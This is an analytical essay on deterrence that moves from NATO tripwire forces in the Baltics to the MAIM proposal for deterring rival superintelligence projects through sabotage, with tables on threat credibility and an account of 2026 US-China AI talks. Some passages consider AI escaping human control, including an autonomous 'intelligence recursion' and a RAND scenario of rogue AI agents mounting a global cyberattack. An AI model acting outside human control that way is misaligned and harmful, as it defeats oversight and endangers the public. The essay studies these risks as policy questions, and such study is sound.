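In 2016 NATO agreed to station a multinational battle group of about 1,200 troops in each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, and some observers described the aim as deterrence by tripwire. In a war game that RAND reported the same year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast, writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, worried that Russia could seize territory and then use a veiled nuclear threat to discourage a counterattack. The shared risk of nuclear war would then protect Russia, because NATO would have to make the next move.

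The battle groups are also meant to reassure the allies they protect. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg studied reassurance in "Trivial Tripwires?" (2022), largely through surveys of defense experts in the Baltics and Central Europe. According to *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a response to their article, they compared tripwires, fighting forces, temporary demonstrations and forces offshore by how strongly each signals resolve and capability. They argue for fighting forces, such as a permanent overseas base. One would expect this conclusion from surveys of people whose countries could be defeated in 60 hours, since a tripwire offers them revenge or liberation but not protection. It is not direct evidence about deterrence, though, because an adversary may fear a force that the ally finds inadequate.

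*Dangerous allies* (Banka, 2025) describes the charge that small states with generous security guarantees behave recklessly, and that the Baltic states in particular could one day draw the United States into a war. A tripwire should make this danger worse, because it leaves the country that sends the troops less room to stay out. The fear of entrapment and the doubts about tripwires cannot both be entirely right, because if soldiers' deaths would not force the United States to fight Russia, a reckless ally could not use them to drag it into a war.

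### What a tripwire commits a state to

Even a tripwire that works as intended commits the sender only to some kind of response. In the table of American responses, sending an army avoids the penalty for inaction and brings a quarter of the loss of nuclear retaliation. The United States would still choose the army if that penalty rose from 20 to 200. The garrison could make nuclear retaliation the best choice only if every lesser response brought about as large a loss or failed to satisfy the public and preserve the country's reputation. Martin's argument about the warnings to Iraq, that severe conventional punishment can be enough, applies here too.

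The American advisers stationed in Korea failed to deter the invasion of June 1950, but the United States then fought there for three years without using nuclear weapons. It would probably have intervened even if no advisers had been there, so the war is weak evidence about tripwires, but it shows that a large response can still stop short of massive retaliation.

Officials in Cold War war games behaved in much the same way. One participant told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had at first expected it to be easy to devise situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. His first game was meant to study events at Strategic Air Command headquarters, on the assumption that a war in Europe would quickly become nuclear. After many games, "nothing much ever happened" there. Players risk nothing in a game, so this is weak evidence about real leaders, but it suggests that people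 who have to make the decisions look for options short of nuclear war.

In Western Europe, the United States connected its troops to nuclear weapons in other ways. It kept tactical nuclear weapons there, which commanders might have had to use or lose to an advancing enemy. Eisenhower's advance authorizations also covered the American commander in Europe. These arrangements did more to make a nuclear response likely than the deaths of any number of soldiers would have.

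A conventional response may still be enough to deter. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if he keeps the territory and loses 5 if an American army drives him out. He will hold back if he thinks the army has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding. If he thinks its chances are even, he expects to gain 2.5 by attacking, and a risk of general war of about 2.4 percent is enough to stop him. Without the army, it would take a risk of about 9 percent. A tripwire that reliably brings a conventional war can therefore deter with a much smaller risk of nuclear war. But if a quick conquest persuades the United States not to send the army, the attacker faces neither the army nor the risk that fighting it would create.

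## Ambiguous threats against AI training runs

Dulles and Schelling were mostly concerned with protecting territory, where an attack means crossing a border. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied deterrence to AI projects, which have no border and are mostly run by private companies. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, when the paper was published.

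### The MAIM proposal

Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop new weapons fast enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, an advantage they call a strategic monopoly. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone. In both cases, they argue, other states would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project before it was finished. A state that expects this has reason not to try. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

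In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry most about reaching superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

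Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default. The most advanced AI projects need huge data centers that are hard to hide or protect, so a capable state can already spy on them and disrupt them. They argue that a state should expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk is unacceptable, and that no treaty is necessary as long as states recognize this.

The tactics they list form an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, finally, broader hostilities that might threaten things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want governments to make the ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and allowing inspections. The agreement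 not to fortify would be modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, two AI policy researchers, complained that it was unclear whether the paper described how states will behave or how they should. A reply posted beneath their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. According to the reply, it is a fact that large AI projects are vulnerable, and the recommendation is that states keep them vulnerable as the technology changes.

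### Preemption instead of retaliation

Critics also argued that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAD relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on preemption, similar to the US action against Iran's nuclear program. A state practicing MAIM would disrupt a project in response to an imminent threat rather than an attack, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can establish who was responsible.

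This difference matters for the old doubt about credibility. Unlike massive retaliation, sabotage would come before the rival had what it wanted, and might prevent the rival from getting it. The lower rungs of the ladder are therefore closer to deterrence by denial, while the top rung, which threatens non-AI assets, is deterrence by punishment. Whether existential stakes make such threats more believable is a separate question, as is whether the prospect of losing a project is enough to deter a rival.

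However, a government that preempts has to act on an estimate of what its rival will soon be able to do, whereas one that retaliates knows it has been attacked. The rival also has to guess what will alarm the first government.

### The defense of vague redlines

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM has no trigger as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, because AI improves in small steps and it is not obvious which one should prompt a rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the original paper did name a redline, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not require precise redlines stated in advance. In their view, a government deters by shaping its rival's perception of risk. It can do this with precise redlines, ambiguity or ongoing dialogue, and they favor using all three. If everything else fails, they say, the rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has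 crossed a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is American cyber deterrence. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They add that laws often use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

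The power grid is weak evidence, as peace in the 1950s was for massive retaliation, because rivals may not have wanted to black out the United States outside a war and would have had to fear conventional retaliation too. It is also an easy case, since everyone knows roughly what act is forbidden and American officials would notice it within minutes. Officials have been vague only about how much damage would bring a nuclear response. With AI, the forbidden activity may be unclear, and the government making the threat may not detect it.

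The comparison with law has a similar weakness. Drivers learn what "reasonable" means because courts apply it to one case after another. Two rival governments have no court to do this and would have to learn from each other's reactions.

American cyber deterrence may undermine MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that threat protects the power grid, it may also protect American data centers, and so discourage the sabotage on which MAIM depends. They suggest that the United States could go further and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotages its AI projects, though they call this risky. Kaufmann's doubts about massive retaliation apply here too, since a president might not be willing to start a nuclear war over a damaged data center.

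### What the target has to know

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a redline can be too vague. They reject artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a threshold, calling it vacuous. The term refers loosely to AI that matches human abilities, and experts disagree about what would count. A government told not to build AGI could not tell whether its next training run was forbidden, so it would not know how to comply. Schelling's example of "go back" has the same problem, because it doesn't specify how far.

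"Superintelligence" now has this problem too. Donald Trump's administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. When the United States and China announced a dialogue on the subject in September 2026, the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts. In that usage, a warning against developing super intelligence would cover an ordinary chatbot. Diplomats could resolve the ambiguity, but they would first have to agree on a term for what they wanted to forbid.

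An intelligence recursion is a better threshold because it describes an activity. Its weakness is that the research must be fully autonomous to count. Suppose AI systems do part of AI research almost instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. If the systems do half the work, research goes twice as fast. If they do 80 percent, it goes five times as fast, and at 90 percent, ten times. The tenfold speedup in Hendrycks and colleagues' example could therefore arrive while people were still doing a tenth of the work, and a government could truthfully say that no recursion had begun. Real research would speed up less neatly because experiments take computing time, but a precise line at full autonomy would still let a government speed up research greatly without crossing it.

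David Abecassis makes this objection in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects AI to speed up AI research smoothly, so that no single step clearly justifies a response. He compares this to salami slicing.

A somewhat vague line would help here, as it did in the earlier example of a territory divided into ten steps. A government could warn that it would act if its rival automated most of its AI research, without specifying the exact share. The rival would know what kind of activity was dangerous and could stay well clear of it, but it could not safely go to 89 percent. This is the best argument for the position Hendrycks and Khoja defend, and it works only because the rival already knows roughly what to avoid.

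A government could also be vague about how, or whether, it would respond. Hendrycks and colleagues want the response to be clear, so they ask states to spell out the escalation ladder. The survey experiments on nuclear threats mostly support their view.

Their claim that MAIM is the default, however, depends on states being deterred even if nobody has made a threat. This resembles existential deterrence, and Schelling's objection to vague threats also applies to it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments see the situation this way. They note that most people regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data center as completely unacceptable. A government might also read the lack of any response to one powerful model after another as tolerance. That inference would be wrong if its rival intended to act only against a recursion, but the rival would have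 had to say so to prevent the mistake.

Covert sabotage makes this harder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that sabotage can warn a rival, and they may be right that a government need not know who sabotaged its project to fear sabotage. But it must at least recognize the damage as sabotage. If its engineers take the damage for an ordinary fault, they will repair it and continue, and the government will learn nothing about where the line is.

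### What the threatener has to see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. The government making the threat could err in two ways. American spies might overlook a powerful new model design in China, and the United States would do nothing until it was too late. Or American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush toward superintelligence, and order an unnecessary attack.

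Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to watch, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. He cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spent on comparable systems. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Work is also spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Governments may release false information to seem less advanced than they are. A spy who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so monitoring itself raises tensions.

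DeepSeek shows that analysts can misjudge how cheaply a rival is advancing. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as using a vast number of AI systems and which would presumably need a great deal of hardware. But a recursion uses models that developers have already trained, so from outside, a data center full of automated researchers could look much like one that serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the danger of attacking the wrong data center and propose inspections to reduce it.

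Better intelligence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but a government that only becomes quicker to act makes fewer of one kind and more of the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparable situations, a rival has crossed the line in 10.

| How the government decides | Crossings it answers | Crossings it misses | Attacks on a rival that has not crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for strong evidence | 5 | 5 | 5 |
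| Acts on weak evidence | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| Has inspectors on site | 9 | 1 | 2 |

A government that acts on weak evidence misses only one crossing, but three-quarters of its attacks are mistakes. Its rival then faces a 30 percent chance of attack (27 in 90) even when it respects the line, so respecting the line gives it much less of the safety that Schelling thought a deterrent threat must provide. Arnold fears that pressure could build until each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and concludes that it must attack first.

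Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that clear escalation ladders and verification would make mistaken attacks less likely than in an unregulated race. The first point is fair, since a frightened government could attack a data center without a doctrine. But a government that has publicly threatened to stop a recursion will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report, which is a version of Sagan's commitment trap. Ambiguity has one advantage here, because a government that has not said exactly where its line is can ignore a doubtful report without visibly backing down.

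Secrecy would probably not protect a country suspected of building superintelligence, although it can protect a suspected country in Baliga and Sjöström's model. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, leaving such a project alone may be worse than attacking it, and suspicion would then make an attack more likely, as it may have in Iraq. An innocent government would have good reason to open its data centers if inspectors could confirm what was happening there without learning how to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do these inspections, but they call the idea speculative.

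### Whether there is time to respond

Abecassis cites the view that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, and he thinks that waiting for one means reacting about as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

Months may be enough for a single attack, but they leave little time for gradual escalation, which is meant to give the other side a chance to back down. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI. If the leading country began a recursion that made its research ten times faster, it would make 20 months' worth of progress in the first two months, while its rival made two. The lead would grow from six months to two years. In those two months, the rival would have to notice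 the recursion, convince its leaders to act, try something mild, find out whether it had worked, and try something stronger.

Abecassis considers drawing the line earlier, by forbidding the development of models capable of automating AI research, but expects this to be difficult because AI progress is broad. A model designed to be good at programming will also be good at much of AI research, and developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training run, through further training or better tools. A threat against a particular training run could therefore come too early to be justified, or too late, after a run that had looked harmless.

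He would rather draw the line at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which a rival could monitor much more easily. He acknowledges that states would then delay some of the benefits of advanced AI as well as its dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines with wider safety margins, and expect inspections to make them enforceable.

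Abecassis finds the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues circular. They say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, but a state must be able to tell whether a line has been crossed before it can credibly threaten to enforce it. The only way out he describes is to threaten assets not clearly connected with dangerous AI work, which he compares to blackmail. The argument is not entirely circular, because a state could base its first threats on the intelligence it already has and use them to press for inspections. But it would then be making those threats when its information is poorest and mistakes are most likely.

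### What governments have said

Abecassis, writing before Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. The wording on AI that the American and Chinese governments published in September 2026 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's accounts of the November talks contain no such threat, and they mention neither sabotage nor a level of AI development that either side would refuse to tolerate. A government could still have given a warning in private.

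MAIM's proponents would expect recent changes in American policy to alarm a rival. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's calls for international cooperation. Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Export controls are not a threat in Schelling's sense, because they slow a rival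 directly whether or not it fears an attack.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that Chinese and US officials had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They promised a further exchange in November ("by November" in the American text).

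In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The channel would also let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

The most definite result announced by late November came from Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's foreign ministry referred more generally to keeping AI under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí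 rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The same article notes that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Nor have they said whether sabotaging a data center would count as a major military operation.

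The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether this was the exchange they had promised for November. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have not announced inspections, advance notice of large training runs, or any shared account of what either would consider a dangerous project. Talks about testing could eventually give them a common vocabulary for discussing these matters. The incident channel might help sooner, since a government that saw signs of a recursion could ask about them before acting. However, Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report its own serious incidents, not to question the other about theirs.

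## Shared risk and tripwires applied to AI training runs

A government that understands and believes a threat of sabotage may still carry on with its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) give a reason in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM. If the government complies, it has to halt its program, and if it refuses, a rival may wreck the program. It loses roughly the same thing either way, so it might as well gamble that the rival will fail or never try. Dulles never faced this problem, because Soviet leaders in the 1950s risked losing Moscow if they attacked West Berlin but gave up only West Berlin if they stayed out.

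### What sabotage costs the target

In Schelling's formula, a threat deters only if its probability is above 1/(1 + *X*), where 1 is what the target gains by defying the threat unpunished and *X* is what it loses if punished. If sabotage leaves the target exactly as well off as halting would, *X* is zero and no probability is enough. In practice sabotage leaves the target a little worse off, because it has also wasted the money and time it put into the project. The figures below are invented, and the second row values that waste at a quarter of what success would bring.

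| Punishment for defying the threat | *X* | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the project | 0 | None is enough |
| Loss of the project and the money spent on it | 0.25 | Above 80% |
| The same, with heavy economic sanctions | 1 | Above 50% |
| Wider war | 9 | Above 10% |

A threat of sabotage alone therefore has to be close to certain, which means the rival must be very likely both to attempt sabotage and to succeed. A rival that is 90 percent likely to attempt sabotage and 85 percent likely to succeed if it tries has only about a 77 percent chance of sabotaging the project. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that success would be so likely, since a government can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. Repeated attempts could make up for this. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, four attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

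But sabotage that only delays the project may not deter at all, even if it succeeds. If finishing late is still worth half as much as finishing on time, the worst result of defiance is better than halting. The sabotage might still be worth carrying out to gain time, but then it works by denial, and threatening it adds little.

The sum at risk also shrinks as the project proceeds. A government that has spent nothing can save its whole budget by staying out. One that has spent four-fifths can save only the last fifth, and in this example it would stop only if the probability of sabotage exceeded 96 percent. Physical attacks cost the target more than corrupted software does, because they can destroy chips that the government could have used for something else if it had halted the training run.

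Abecassis's deterrence checklist for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a similar condition, that the potency of the threat exceed the potential net gains from defying it. This is stricter than Schelling's formula, under which a nearly certain punishment that also takes away the prize can deter even if it is smaller than the prize. The difference matters little here, because nobody can promise near-certain sabotage.

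These figures also assume that halting leaves a state no worse off, which is true only if its rival halts too. Suppose that a state which halts alone loses 4, because the rival carries on and wins. Deterring it then requires a probability above 95 percent if the threat is sabotage, or above 50 percent if the threat is a war costing 9. If losing the race is as bad as the war, no threat of war works. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that mutual destruction no longer deters a state that regards losing as the worse outcome.

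A government that wants to stop a rival's project with threats would therefore have to restrain its own project too. Hendrycks and his coauthors intend MAIM to be mutual, so they can answer this objection in principle. But a state that threatens the leading project while racing to overtake it is asking its rival to accept defeat, and should expect a refusal.

### The case for raising costs and steering methods

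Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr by holding MAIM to a lower standard. They argue that it can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Its rivals can apply pressure in steps, each showing that they are willing to go further. The state will have to spend resources on protecting its project instead of on research. If it fortifies the project and refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals will learn that its intentions are hostile. They can also reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to push the state toward safer ones.

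This last argument is stronger than it first appears, because the narrower demand leaves the target with something to lose. A state told to abandon AI gets nothing by complying, while a state told to avoid one method can still use a slower one. We can keep *X* at 0.25 and assume the slower method is worth some fraction of what the recursion would bring.

| Value of the slower method | Probability of sabotage needed to deter a recursion |
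|---|---|
| 0 (no alternative) | Above 80% |
| 0.3 | Above 56% |
| 0.7 | Above 24% |
| 0.9 | Above 8% |

If the slower method is nearly as good, a fairly uncertain threat can be enough to deter use of the faster one. Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably reply that their critics have tested the wrong threat.

Whatever makes the slower method attractive to the target may alarm the government making the threat. If that government mainly fears that a recursion would produce a system nobody can control, it should welcome a rival taking a safer route to the same capabilities. If it fears domination, it gains little besides time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a response to a bid for unilateral dominance, and steering seems least useful against such a bid.

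Raising a project's cost has a similar limit. If a project would gain a state 1 if it succeeds and lose it 0.25 if it is sabotaged, a 90 percent chance of successful sabotage gives it an expected value of −0.125, so the state stays out. If spending 0.2 on protection cuts that chance to 50 percent, the expected value rises to 0.175 and the state proceeds. The threat has made the project more expensive without preventing it. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that such protection is visible and would justify sterner measures. They do not believe that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the full response. But that response would then have to include something much worse than losing the project.

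This brings back the disproportion that troubled the critics of massive retaliation. An uncertain threat deters only if the punishment is far worse than losing the project, and the obvious punishment of that size is a war that would also ruin the government making the threat. In Schelling's model, with the figures used earlier, threatening an 11 percent chance of war is no longer worthwhile once the threat has about a one in three chance of failing. Failure seems fairly likely when the target may not know which training run is forbidden, whereas Eisenhower's critics knew what would set off a war.

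Even the value of 9 for a war may be too high, since it measures the war's harm relative to the target's gain. If leaders think superintelligence is worth three times as much, the same war counts for only 3, and the required probability rises from 10 to 25 percent. The beliefs that make the target more willing to risk war also make the threatener more willing to attack. A RAND study quoted in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the first state's lead to last.

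Simulations point in the same direction. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants were asked what the United States should do if China reached AGI before any American company. How seriously they considered responses that might destabilize a crisis depended on how large and lasting they thought the first state's advantage would be. This was a game, and the participants represented only one side, but the other side's leaders would probably reason similarly about their own project.

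Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. The dispute matters for credibility because, according to Sagan, a response's legitimacy is one of the things an adversary uses to estimate whether it will come. At present most governments would probably side with the owner of the data center. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

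### Whether sabotage carries a risk of war

Schelling got around the disproportion by having the war come from a loss of control, so that no leader had to choose it. His argument applies here only if sabotage creates a real danger of war that neither side fully manages. MAIM's proponents try to remove that danger with an agreed escalation ladder and remote data centers. These sensible precautions make sabotage easier to carry out, and hence more believable, but also less frightening. The better they work, the closer the threat comes to the second row of the first table, where it must be more than 80 percent certain.

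Covert sabotage probably creates very little shared risk. A state that corrupts a rival's training run hopes the rival will blame its own engineers. War can follow only if the victim discovers the sabotage, decides to answer with force and then cannot contain the fighting. If the chances of these three steps are 30, 20 and 10 percent, the chance of war is 0.6 percent, far below the 10 percent that the example requires. The risk also cannot influence the target unless the target knows about it.

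Any danger mainly affects the decision of the saboteur, who must consider how the target will respond once it discovers the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney make this point when they argue that sabotage may itself be deterrable. They write that Chinese leaders might leave American data centers alone because they prefer the risk that the United States will achieve superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

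*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) warns that open attack may become the only way left to stop a rival's AI project. Governments will guard valuable projects more closely, better surveillance will expose saboteurs, and the projects may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own security flaws. Even now, the paper notes, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. If projects come to resist both cyberattack and sabotage, a government that wants to stop one will have to threaten missile strikes. It might then fire on the wrong data center, perhaps because the rival has hidden its most advanced work, and risk a nuclear reply.

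Such a threat would carry plenty of shared risk, but a government could not raise that risk a little at a time, which Schelling wanted it to be able to do. If the lower rungs of the escalation ladder stop working, a government can do almost nothing or it can bomb another nuclear power's territory, and its adversary doubts that it would bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this need not happen to every state. States with weaker cyber forces would lose the lower rungs first, and might see bombing as their only way to protect themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

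How soon this could happen is in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers give off too much heat to go easily underground, that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that fixing these weaknesses would take time that a racing state does not want to spend. They may be right about the next few years, but their argument depends on the projects staying concentrated at a few sites. In his own later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr assumes that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country. He argues that neither the United States nor China can do that without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case if a few sites hold most of the computing power needed for a dangerous run, but Mazarr does if a state can divide the work among many sites.

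The choice of targets could also widen a conflict. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that physical strikes under MAIM might hit the energy infrastructure that training depends on as well as the computers. Power stations may also serve homes and hospitals, so an attack its planners considered limited could look much broader to the country attacked. This is the kind of uncontrolled danger Schelling described, although it would begin with a deliberate attack.

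AI systems could add a source of danger that he did not foresee. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series includes a scenario in which a simulated committee of senior American officials must advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which act on their own and outside human control. One of the participants' main tasks was to establish who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to be hard because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, and an attack by a swarm of systems without a clear operator might be impossible to attribute.

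If rogue agents damaged a data center during a crisis, its owner might reasonably mistake the damage for the sabotage a rival had threatened, even though neither government had decided to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter without attribution. That may hold when a government is deciding whether to start a project, but it is much less reassuring after the damage is done, when an angry government has to decide whom to punish. As with the stray aircraft of 1962, though, somebody would still have to order the response.

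A training run that could produce a system nobody controls is a shared risk, because it endangers the state running it as well as its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even the state's allies would be gravely concerned. But only the state running the project controls the source of the risk, Schelling's roulette box. A rival that wanted the project stopped could start a reckless project of its own and offer to halt if the first state did. That would add a second source of risk, and the threat would sway only a government that believed AI to be that dangerous, not one confident that it could control its systems.

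### Stopping a run that has started

A government that discovers a forbidden training run already under way is trying to compel its rival to stop, and compellence needs pressure that continues until the rival gives in. Suppose the run lasts 20 weeks and, from the first week, the government acts in a way that exposes both countries to a 1 percent weekly risk of war. If the rival never stops, the total risk is about 18 percent. Both countries bear that full risk, and the rival still has its model at the end.

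The rival might stop at once, but whether it should depends on how long the run has left. Schelling's box could spin indefinitely, so a target that survived one week faced the same choice the next, whereas a training run ends. With a gain of 1 from finishing and a loss of 9 from war, the rival will accept a total risk of up to 10 percent over the remaining weeks. If the weekly risk is 1 percent, the rival should halt when 20 weeks remain but finish when 10 remain, because the total risk is then 9.6 percent.

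| Weeks left in the run | Weekly risk of war needed to make the rival halt |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above 0.53% |
| 10 | Above 1.05% |
| 5 | Above 2.09% |
| 2 | Above 5.13% |
| 1 | Above 10% |

A government that notices the run late must therefore create far more danger each week than one that notices early, and it will have had less time to check its intelligence, persuade its allies or try milder measures. The owner of Schelling's box, by contrast, could keep the odds low and wait.

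The table assumes that success comes on the day the run ends. Developers usually train and test a model further before using it, which would give the threatening government extra weeks. That government might have much longer if AI is slow to produce military power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI. The country that built it would still have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost.

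Mazarr expects the opposite problem if the change is fast. He argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack, so its rival's threat would no longer work. A threatener therefore has the most leverage when AI converts slowly into power, which is also when it has the least reason to risk a war. If AI converts quickly, the threatener has a strong reason to make the threat but very little time in which the threat could work.

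In one respect, stopping a training run is easier than complying in the cases Schelling considered. He worried that the box might go off while the Soviet government was still arranging to comply, but engineers can halt a run within minutes. They cannot easily prove that it has stopped for good, because developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, and a government could halt the run in view of its rival's satellites and resume it somewhere else. The threatener would have to decide when to end the pressure without knowing whether its threat had worked.

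A state that threatens to stop a rival's training run may also have the less dangerous option of stealing the finished model. CNAS advises the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article counted model theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. A government that expects to be able to steal the model loses less if the run succeeds, so its rival has reason to doubt that it would risk a war to stop the run. The option of theft therefore weakens the threat, though theft may be the better policy.

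CNAS also urges American officials to run a scenario exercise on under what circumstances, and how, they might act to keep China from building AGI. It warns that AGI might not emerge as a distinct or observable event, in which case officials could not tell how many weeks they had left.

### What could serve as a tripwire

Tripwires could in principle help either side. A state with an AI project could use one to protect its data centers from sabotage. A state that wants to prevent a forbidden training run could look for an arrangement in which the run would trigger a response that the state could not easily avoid. Both uses extend Cold War reasoning by analogy, and the people who have proposed inspectors and sanctions for AI had other purposes.

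Foreign staff at a data center would be the closest equivalent to the West Berlin garrison. If American engineers helped to run a data center in an allied country, a missile attack on it would kill some of them and put pressure on the United States to respond. However, Musgrave and Ward found only a modest effect when the dead were soldiers. Engineers also would not shoot back, so a president would not have to choose between reinforcing and abandoning a local fight. Malicious software would not hurt them. Their presence might offer some protection against bombing, but that would weaken MAIM, which depends on the projects remaining vulnerable.

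Inspectors seem more promising. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to verify what a data center is doing, but they would also act as a tripwire. A government that wanted to begin a forbidden run at an inspected site would first have to deceive the inspectors or expel them. Expelling them would be an obvious act at a known time, much like breaking the plate glass to which Slantchev compared American troops in Europe. It would also come before the run, when stopping would save the project's owner the most and the rival would have the most time to react.

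This works only at sites that a government has declared. A government may also have innocent reasons to remove inspectors, because inspections can reveal sensitive information, a problem that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider central to verification. An expulsion would give the rival government better evidence than before, but it would not commit it or anyone else to a response.

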